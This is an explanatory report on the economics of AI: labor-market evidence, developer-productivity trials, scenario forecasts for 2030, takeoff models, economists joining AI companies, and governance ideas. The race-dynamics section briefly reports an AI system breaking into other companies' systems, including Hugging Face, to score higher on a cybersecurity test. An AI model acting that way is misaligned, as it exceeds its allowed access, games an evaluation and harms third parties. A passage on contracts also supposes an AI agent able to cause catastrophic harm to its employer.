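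Some of this pattern is inevitable. If AI can do almost nothing in a job, every measure scores that job near zero, whereas a tax preparer can score high on a measure of what AI could do and low on a measure of what people use it for. Slok also suggests that high-scoring jobs tend to mix tasks that AI does well with tasks that are hard to automate, so their scores depend on how a measure treats the mix. A finding that "exposed" workers are losing jobs can therefore depend on which measure the researcher picked.

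*AI and Jobs*, a study from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organization in Washington, looked for several kinds of labor market damage using five measures of exposure to AI from four papers. It found little sign of damage with any of the measures, but it dates from August 2025.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The same month, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

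Brynjolfsson and ADP now run a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 it showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year.

Apollo (2026) charts employment in white-collar and other exposed industries and marks the start of the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, the trade war and lower immigration as possible explanations, other than AI, for changes in employment. The rate increases began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and they hit technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

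The Stanford economists partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm. If high interest rates make a software company cut back equally on young programmers and young receptionists, the comparison removes the effect. It doesn't if companies respond to any downturn by cutting junior programming jobs first. So the payroll data make AI a plausible cause, but can't distinguish its effect from that of an ordinary hiring slump concentrated in the same jobs.

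In *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory also saw weaker hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs. Both findings can be true because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people also described few layoffs but less hiring.

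McCrory's boss, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within the following year.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

Programmers are the best-studied workers in this literature, and their work is the closest to AI research. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

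Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had reduced that time by 20 percent.

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 models and among developers who knew their code extremely well, so it is a poor guide to the effects of current tools. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed remains more relevant, because many later estimates of AI's value still come from asking developers how much faster they are.

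METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that AI had cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understated the benefit. METR concluded that it needed a different design.

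Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.), followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But developers under such an order could also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

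Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures apply to the same developers, each additional 1 percent of coding brought only about a quarter of a percent more releases. This looks like a weak-link problem. Once code is easy to produce, progress depends on reviewing it, testing it and deciding what is worth building.

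### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published a model that turns assumptions about AI into forecasts for the whole labor market. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give no probabilities for their scenarios, and McCrory is one of the authors. The core is a task-based model with σ at 0.5. For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly

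TFP gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labor's share of income, m is the share of work that AI can affect, d is how often people use it for that work, and a is the saving each time, in logarithms. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work, people use it 40 percent of the time, and a is 0.45, so productivity rises about 3 percent.

This is close to Acemoglu's formula, but Korinek and colleagues solve the full model, which also works for large changes, and they add unemployment. They divide workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, and AI affects only these jobs in the model. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some of these workers have to find jobs in the other group, for example as electricians or care workers.

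Two frictions turn that move into unemployment. Each year, wages in cognitive jobs close only half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Laid-off workers then search in both groups, but an hour of searching in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as an hour in their own. That figure fits past job changes, but the two more dramatic scenarios use 8 and 4 percent, on the assumption that switching gets harder when many people try at once.

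| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI (m × d) | n/a | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work done by AI alone | n/a | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | n/a | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | n/a | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
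| Wages in cognitive jobs | n/a | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs | n/a | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also add capital, such as data centers. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI, which accounts for about five of the 8.3 percentage points of added GDP. Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, total labor income is almost the same as without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly the entire gain. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP.

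The unemployment figures depend on how quickly wages fall, and Korinek and colleagues say economists have not agreed on that speed. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the wage gap closed by a tenth each year, those wages would be 3 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The average wage in the extreme scenario ranges from 9 percent below its no-AI level to 30 percent above it, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

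Korinek and colleagues also had a polling firm ask 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about five of the model's inputs: what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions varied widely. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. Forty percent thought AI would never make a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

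They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above its no-AI level and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because only 3,259 people answered all five questions and the calculation used the substantial scenario's own values for everything the survey didn't ask about, such as how fast wages adjust.

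### Why research adds so little here

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. But Korinek also worked on the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which modest automation can lead to explosive growth.

Both models use the same kind of ideas production function, but with different inputs. In the scenarios, research gets a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so AI raises research effort only as much as it raises GDP, which is 32 percent in the extreme case. The return to research is about 0.35, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, so a permanent 32 percent rise in research effort would eventually add about 10 percent to the stock of ideas. Most of that gain would arrive decades after 2030. In the other model, better software directly increases the number of AI researchers, and the return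 to software research is about 1.

The second, more important difference is that new ideas in the scenarios make people more productive but never improve AI. The model takes AI's abilities in each year as given, so any acceleration from AI doing AI research has to be built into the assumptions. The small estimate of AI's effect through research is therefore not evidence against a takeoff. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an explosion and that the estimate is probably a lower bound.

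### Can labor data help to forecast takeoff?

Joel Becker, a former economist who worked on METR's 2025 trial, thinks most labor research is a distraction from the important questions. In *Economists, mobilize*, he lists these as how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about both. He does not prioritize small-scale studies of "yesterday's AI", and he considers questions about labor and adoption central only insofar as they affect what AI companies themselves will be able to do.

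Korinek and colleagues reply in their conclusion that economists could measure every input to their model, so "those data will tell us which scenario we are in." But their three scenarios share a starting point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, which limits how soon the data could show which one is correct. National employment data, like the growth data Nordhaus examined, would also give little warning of a takeoff that starts inside a few laboratories.

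Studies of AI and work supply numbers that takeoff models need. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of today's feedback loop relied on Anthropic's engineers reporting that AI made them four times as productive. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's engineers overestimated by the same factor, AI made them 2.7 times as productive, and the estimated strength of the loop would fall from 56 percent of what an explosion requires to about 40 percent. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to different people using much better tools, but a new trial could test this.

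Adoption outside the AI labs also affects the slower feedback loops, in which revenue pays for more chips. If releases keep rising much more slowly than coding, revenue may also lag behind coding, and a takeoff that needs more chips would take longer.

The research Becker wants includes randomized trials of AI on real technical work and repeated surveys of how much AI helps technical workers. He therefore disagrees with labor economists mainly about which workers to study.

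## Economists move into AI companies and safety groups

AI companies have the best data on how AI changes AI research, and a growing number of economists have gone to work for them. A smaller group has joined nonprofits that assess the companies' models.

### The companies' economics teams

OpenAI's economists used to belong to AGI Readiness, a team led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. The economists moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had just become the company's first chief economist.

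The team now works mostly on jobs and firms. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist* offers $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity to people with a PhD in economics or a related field. It lists three research areas, which are measurement of AI's effects, macroeconomics and the labor market. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* also lists recursive self-improvement and the distribution of economic power among the team's interests, but the only example it gives is a paper on how AI agents affect work.

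Anthropic started with outside advisers. In 2025 it set up an Economic Advisory Council with ten members, including Anton Korinek, to comment on its research into labor markets and growth. Korinek took no pay to stay independent, according to Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*.

The next year he took a job at the company. In March 2026 Anthropic combined its economists with two other research teams to form the Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Korinek leads the institute's work on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. Anthropic also hired Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI to connect its economics research to model training.

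Google DeepMind advertised in January 2026 for a chief AGI economist. The job covered "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources," according to Business Today (2026). In May the company appointed Alex Imas director of AGI economics, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026).

| Economist | Came from | Went to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
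| Aaron Chatterji | Duke (on leave) | OpenAI, chief economist | 2024 |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR | Left OpenAI in September 2025 |
| Anton Korinek | University of Virginia (on leave) | Anthropic | March 2026 |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Anthropic | March 2026 |
| Alex Imas | University of Chicago (on leave) | Google DeepMind | May 2026 |
| Charles Jones | Stanford (on leave) | Anthropic | By July 2026 |

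Some of these economists also advise governments. In July, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh chose Jones to help lead a task force on productivity and jobs. The other two leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and a Microsoft executive, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic says Jones serves as an independent expert. The economist and former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke has also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission.

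### METR, GovAI and the Elasticity Institute

Before joining METR, Cunningham earned a PhD from the London School of Economics, taught in Stockholm, and worked as an economist at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. At OpenAI he helped write the company's main study of how people use ChatGPT. His colleagues at METR include Becker and Parker Whitfill, who worked on the first estimates of whether compute limits automated research.

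METR assesses the risks of frontier AI. It wants economists because judging future risks requires knowing how capable AI systems will be, which depends on whether progress is about to speed up (METR, 2026).

Karthik Tadepalli, who built the model with separate conditions for capability and efficiency, works at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The economist Korinek had already listed GovAI as an affiliation in the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI.

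The Elasticity Institute is the newest and most specialized of these groups. All nine of its known members wrote its paper on recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR. The other seven are Lukas Althoff and Philip Trammell at Stanford, Basil Halperin at Virginia, Brian Jabarian at Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Koh at Columbia, Arjun Ramani at MIT and Cheryl Wu at Yale. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that METR provided money and administrative help and that Constellation, a center for AI safety research in Berkeley, hosted the work.

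This arrangement lets economists work on takeoff without giving up a university post. Outside economics, the investment firm Paradigm turned the paper's models into a web game in which the player runs an AI laboratory and divides its budget among labor, compute and data until AI progress sustains itself. Paradigm says in *RSI Simulator* that the game's settings suit teaching rather than forecasting.

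### How many economists are there?

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI safety researchers with a background in economics. Surveys of the field and records of fellowship programs haven't produced one. Lists of names are a poor substitute, partly because the share depends on who counts as an economist. Becker calls himself a former economist, but his economics career was a pre-doc, a research job that people usually take before starting a PhD, so a count based on doctorates would leave him out.

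The same people appear repeatedly, so counting papers would overstate the group's size. Halperin and Trammell were research assistants on the *ETAI White Paper*, belong to the Elasticity Institute, and co-wrote a 2026 study of economic forecasts. Halperin also worked on the interest-rate papers and the network model of AI research.

Counting company economists would inflate the number in a different way. Economists at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish research on jobs, firms and chatbot use. This research may help governments prepare for AI, but few people would call all of it AI safety.

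### Ways in

Many of the economists now working on takeoff started as students or assistants on other people's projects. The *ETAI White Paper* grew partly out of a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab paid for it. Stanford has since run a course on the subject for graduate students, and BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, has offered one too. Earlier, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute offered fellowships, and Open Philanthropy paid for research and for economists' reviews of its reports.

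Established economists can work on AI with forecasting groups without changing fields. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the public. Economists from Yale, Toronto and Mississippi State worked on the study with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute.

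The career guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* recommends asking people in AI safety what they need before choosing a topic. One of its authors admits being turned down for fellowships many times. The guide points theorists to a list of open questions from the UK AI Security Institute.

One of those questions starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. When an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the contract that guarantees the employer the best result pays the worker a fixed share of output, because the worker then earns more only when the employer does. But Carroll assumed that nothing the worker could do would seriously harm the employer. An AI agent may be able to cause such harm, and a share of output doesn't protect the employer from a disaster whose damage far exceeds anything the agent could lose. The institute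 wants to know what arrangement works best when preventing a catastrophe also makes the AI less useful.

### Why economists stay away

Questions like this can be hard to publish. Economists like to study trade-offs, and the guide warns that a model whose result is an existential catastrophe may not appeal to microeconomics journals. *American Economic Review: Insights* did publish Jones's paper on growth and extinction risk in 2024, but Jones was already one of the best-known growth theorists, and a graduate student looking for a first job takes a bigger risk by working on such questions.

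Reputation is the other obstacle. When Becker flew home from Boston to London in March 2020, Covid cases there were about two weeks behind, and his family laughed at his gloves and mask. He says talking to economists about AI feels much the same. He asks them to put up with being thought cranks to start a *preference cascade*, in which people who have kept a view to themselves speak up after seeing others express it.

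A cascade works only if many economists already agree in private. Becker says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who do, but that doesn't show how common they are.

He also borrows Cunningham's argument that economists should treat AI as urgently as the Second World War or Covid, because there is a more than 10 percent chance that it will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, which would be an unprecedented shock. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 20 percent chance of something similar by 2039, so this forecast is not extreme.

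Becker also argues that economists would be useful, because the field is so short of people that newcomers could quickly do frontier work. He describes METR as in triage, with some of the most basic questions unanswered, and says trained economists could easily do better work than his own.

Becker gives timelines the highest priority, followed by takeoff and then policy, with labor markets and adoption well behind. He gives low priority to a slowdown in computing power because he thinks extreme capabilities may well arrive first.

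That ranking depends on his timelines. If a sharp acceleration is a few years away, studies of how offices adopt chatbots will give governments little of what they need to know in time. If it is decades away, adoption and the supply of chips will shape much of what happens before then, and an economist could reasonably put them near the top. Prioritizing the most urgent scenario can still make sense when the timing is uncertain, because that scenario would leave less time to correct a mistake.

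Some people in AI safety don't want more economists in the field because they think economics inclines people to expect ordinary, gradual change. They would rather fund projects that include economics as one perspective among several.

### Access to data, limits on publication

*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article from July, lists what AI companies offer economists that universities can't: private data, huge computing resources, better pay and possibly stock options. In return, the companies get research that retains some of the authority of an outside expert. Tiku writes that Google and Anthropic had hired Imas, Jones and Korinek since May, although Anthropic had announced Korinek's appointment in March.

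Economists who join AI companies may not be free to publish what they find. Cunningham's departure from OpenAI is the best-documented case. He left after becoming frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on a Wired report. In his farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." At least one other team member had left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

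Brad Carson told the Post that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He compared this to working for Exxon and wanting to write freely about climate change. Carson wouldn't name the companies, so nobody can check how often this happens or whether any of the papers were about economics. He chairs a political action committee that Anthropic supports, so he isn't obviously hostile to the industry.

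Companies can also influence economists who never join them. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has publicly vowed never to work for a big technology company, said most people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic someday. If so, they have a reason to choose topics and recommendations the company won't mind. Even Casper would accept AI company money through a third party, because federal science funding has become uncertain.

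Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effect on workers, expects the new hires to push for more open data and says Anthropic has already shared a lot. But she worries about who will be left outside the companies. Lawmakers are reluctant to act without better evidence, and few experts know the technology well and have the public's trust.

The companies reply that society needs the evidence they are supplying. Google's spokesperson said decision-makers need more data so they can respond to what is actually happening. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said its research produces "better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji wrote that publishing quickly helps policymakers while they can still make decisions.

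Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economics team for a time and left in May 2026, doubts that AI companies' private data are as useful as outsiders assume. At a summit in India in February, policymakers asked her about workers who do outsourced jobs for foreign companies. She told the Post that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT can't show whether an employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. It would be visible in how the employer redesigns its workflow, so economists need data from the employer, which an AI company's records may not contain.

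Mishkin also thinks AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every job disappears and neglect other harms, such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring. This problem is subtler than suppressed findings, because a company can publish everything its economists write and still shape the debate by choosing which questions they study.

The companies' findings so far are both reassuring and alarming. On the day the Pew Research Center reported that 49 percent of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, Google said in a report that AI was helping workers, not replacing them. In a discussion hosted by OpenAI, Chatterji and three other panelists argued that widespread use of AI doesn't automatically lead to immediate job losses. Outside researchers have also found mixed evidence, so either conclusion could be right, but both suit the companies.

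Anthropic, by contrast, published the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, one of which has very high unemployment. This is only slight evidence of freedom to publish, because Anthropic's chief executive had already warned of the same outcome. The new hires also do not simply repeat their employers' forecasts. Imas had forecast only moderate growth shortly before he joined Google, and Jones expects weak links to slow AI's effects. However, they formed those views as professors, so the views are weak evidence of what the companies will let them publish now.

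A better test is whether the companies release figures that could hurt them commercially or invite regulation. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three: how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these, outsiders could see how close a company is to a self-sustaining acceleration. METR says the companies released a lot of useful data on AI research in the first half of 2026 but could release much more. Economists inside the companies are well placed to argue for releasing more. The Anthropic Institute has promised to report candidly on information that only the builders of frontier AI have, which includes these figures.

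### Betting on automation and selling it

Some people with economic training started their own businesses. Becker says Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu would otherwise have gone into academic economics. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, then wrote a widely read series of essays arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and started an investment fund based on his view of AI.

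Unlike most academic forecasters, Aschenbrenner is an investor who loses money if he is wrong, which gives him a reason to be careful. But he also earns more if other people adopt his forecast and bid up the companies he has invested in. His public predictions therefore need the same scrutiny as those of an economist who owns stock in an AI company.

Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train and test their models on job tasks. The founders cited the total wages of the world's workers, more than $60 trillion a year, as a measure of the market.

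Critics in AI safety objected that this would bring the most dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe. Many were also angry on Epoch's behalf. Funders concerned about AI risk had supported it as a neutral source of data, and the critics believed its former staff were using what they had learned there to advance the technology. Others asked what people would live on once nobody needed their labor.

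The founders answer the last objection with growth theory, arguing that an economy that automates everything could become so rich that people without wages would live far better than today on investments and government transfers. This is possible in the models, but whether people without investments benefit would depend on politics, and workers would have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

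Mechanize's founders reply to the objection about speed that full automation is coming whoever builds it, because competition rewards the firms and countries that automate first. Erdil and Besiroglu made much the same argument about restrictions on AI in their 2023 review. Even if they are right, a few years' delay could matter for safety. The argument also weakens the case for the company's benefits, because if others would automate the economy anyway, Mechanize can take credit only for making it happen earlier, which is what its critics object to.

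## What economists have contributed to AI governance

Most economists who write about AI governance think laws and incentives can still change how full automation happens, whereas Mechanize's founders expect competition to bring it about whatever anyone decides. These economists have set out research questions, asked AI companies for data, and proposed taxes and rules. So far their work has influenced economic research more than government action.

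### An agenda and a public statement

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Besides familiar topics such as growth, innovation and inequality, the challenges include the concentration of power, economic rivalry between countries, the spread of information, AI safety, well-being, and how to manage the transition.

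The 2024 white paper behind it, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, covers safety in more detail. In it, the three economists ask under what conditions a society should continue rapid AI progress, slow it down or stop it. They also ask how to reward developers for making systems safe, and whether economists could adapt their measures of social welfare to guide what AI systems aim for.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have also edited a book of sixteen studies with the same title. Aschenbrenner and Jones had already written about growth and extinction risk before the agenda appeared. Its main effect was to list safety alongside growth and wages as a topic other economists could study.

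In July 2026 the same three economists and Tom Cunningham organized a public statement. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by the day it came out, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 two days later.

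The signers say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They believe this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the change and to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

The signers range from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. Axios attributes this range to the statement being "tight and vague." The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that the statement contains no specific policies. Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it was too weak because it sets no principle for government to follow. His own principle is that companies should design AI to help workers rather than replace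 them.

The statement's last sentence comes close to Kurz's principle, but it gives governments no way to decide what to do when helping workers conflicts with faster growth. The bigger gap for AI safety is that the signers name only large-scale job displacement as a risk, and don't mention catastrophic misuse or people losing control of AI.

The statement's effect on lawmakers is hard to see. The day after it came out, House Democrats met to discuss AI policy, with jobs, energy and child safety at the top of the agenda. Guggenheim reports that many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to propose a law on frontier AI.

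The statement probably mattered more among economists. Becker had hoped for a preference cascade, and nearly 2,000 signatures in two days look a little like one. But the first two claims are only about what "may" or "could" happen, so people with very different forecasts could sign. Acemoglu, for example, told Guggenheim that AI could definitely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, but he considered Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs unrealistic.

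### Data that would reveal an acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues have a more specific request, which is for AI companies to publish three kinds of figures.

| Figure | What it would help to show | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | How much progress research produces | Estimates from 2.5× to 10× a year, with little data on training compute since 2024 |
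| Research spending on people, data, experiments and running AI | How fast research effort is growing, and how much AI adds to it | Estimates for staff and total compute, but nothing on running AI |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | How much AI contributes to research | Benchmarks and engineers' own estimates |

The spending figures matter because total research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each. If staff and experiments both triple every year, their log growth rate is 1.10. The hundredfold growth in six months that OpenAI reported for its coding agents' share of research compute is a log rate of about 9.2 a year. If running those agents took 2 percent of the research budget, total effort would grow at

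0.98 × 1.10 + 0.02 × 9.2 = 1.26

At 10 percent of the budget, the rate would be 1.91. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, the return to research would be 0.87 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume it is 1. But a larger budget share is also a sign that AI researchers are adding more, which makes the feedback loop stronger. Outsiders can't work out either effect without knowing the share.

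AI's share of technical advances would be a more direct measure. Suppose AI makes half of a company's advances, and people would make the other half without it. Research then moves twice as fast as with people alone. If AI's share rises to two-thirds after the company adopts a model that scores four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, research moves three times as fast as with people alone. The gain in speed is ln(3/2)/4, or about 10 percent per point, compared with the 15 percent needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. In practice, people and AI work on many advances together, and a simple count would treat a minor bug fix like a new training method.

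Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require companies to publish any of these figures. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring developers to record the compute used to train a model and give the figure to regulators on request. Regulators could combine that figure with capability scores to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but the public wouldn't see the numbers.

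Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The Anthropic Institute has also promised candid reporting, but that promise is too general to guarantee that any particular figure will be published.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps combining companies' figures into industry totals. It suggests that the reports cover how companies divide their compute and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration inside one company, so regulators would need to see each company's figures.

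Governments would also have to decide when a figure is high enough to justify action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls this a difficult problem for any measure of automated research. The economists' 15 percent threshold is one possible answer, but it depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Companies would therefore have to release the first figure in the table before anyone could use the threshold with much confidence.

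### A race between two developers

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an *externality*. The classic example is pollution, and the usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply this idea to AI races, in which the winner gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger. They see such races among researchers competing for promotion, among companies and among countries.

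In an example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one is fast, the fast one has an 80 percent chance. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if both are careful, and each fast developer adds 2 percentage points. A catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion, including $200 billion for each developer, the company's entire value.

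| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Expected gain per developer | Expected damage to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1% | $48 billion | $200 billion |
| One fast, one careful | 3% | $74 billion for the fast one, $14 billion for the careful one | $600 billion |
| Both fast | 5% | $40 billion | $1,000 billion |

Each developer gains $26 billion by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast, and each ends up $8 billion worse off than if both had been careful, while the expected damage to the world is five times as large. Each developer that goes fast adds $400 billion to the expected damage but bears only $4 billion of that increase itself.

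In this example, rushing is worthwhile only if it raises a developer's chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points. If rivals could copy the winner within weeks, the prize would be smaller and developers would have less reason to rush.

Real companies face a problem like the one in the example, where a developer who slows down alone gives up $26 billion. After an AI system broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

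Any charge of more than $26 billion for going fast would make both developers careful, so neither would pay it, and each would be $8 billion better off than in the race. This may be why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

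Making AI companies pay for damage afterward wouldn't give them any more reason to avoid a catastrophe, because each developer would already lose everything it has in one. A government would have to act beforehand, through a charge, compulsory insurance or a safety standard.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the size of the risk. The example also leaves out what users gain from getting better AI sooner. If that gain is worth more than $400 billion, going fast is good for the world despite the added risk. If each fast developer adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, the threshold falls to $40 billion. Jones's estimate of how much society should spend on safety also depends on the unknown size of the risk. Regulators could also set the charge too high and block useful products, or apply it in only one country and leave developers elsewhere free to race.

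### Steering AI and sharing the gains

Acemoglu wants to change the direction of AI development as well as make AI safer. He calls the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work," as Axios reports, and says steering AI must be "a first priority." Governments could do this by funding research on tools that help nurses or teachers, or by taxing companies less for employing people and more for replacing them.

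John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing. He is glad nobody steered the steam engine, and he says the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad makes the related point that people have feared new technologies before.

Cochrane's examples don't show that all steering fails, since governments also paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet. But his objection is strong for general-purpose AI, because the same model can help one programmer and replace another. Governments may be able to tell whether a particular product is used to help workers or replace them, but they will find this much harder to predict while a company is still training the model.

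Steering AI toward tools that complement workers also does little to prevent a dangerous takeoff. An AI that makes human AI researchers ten times as productive complements workers but speeds up AI progress.

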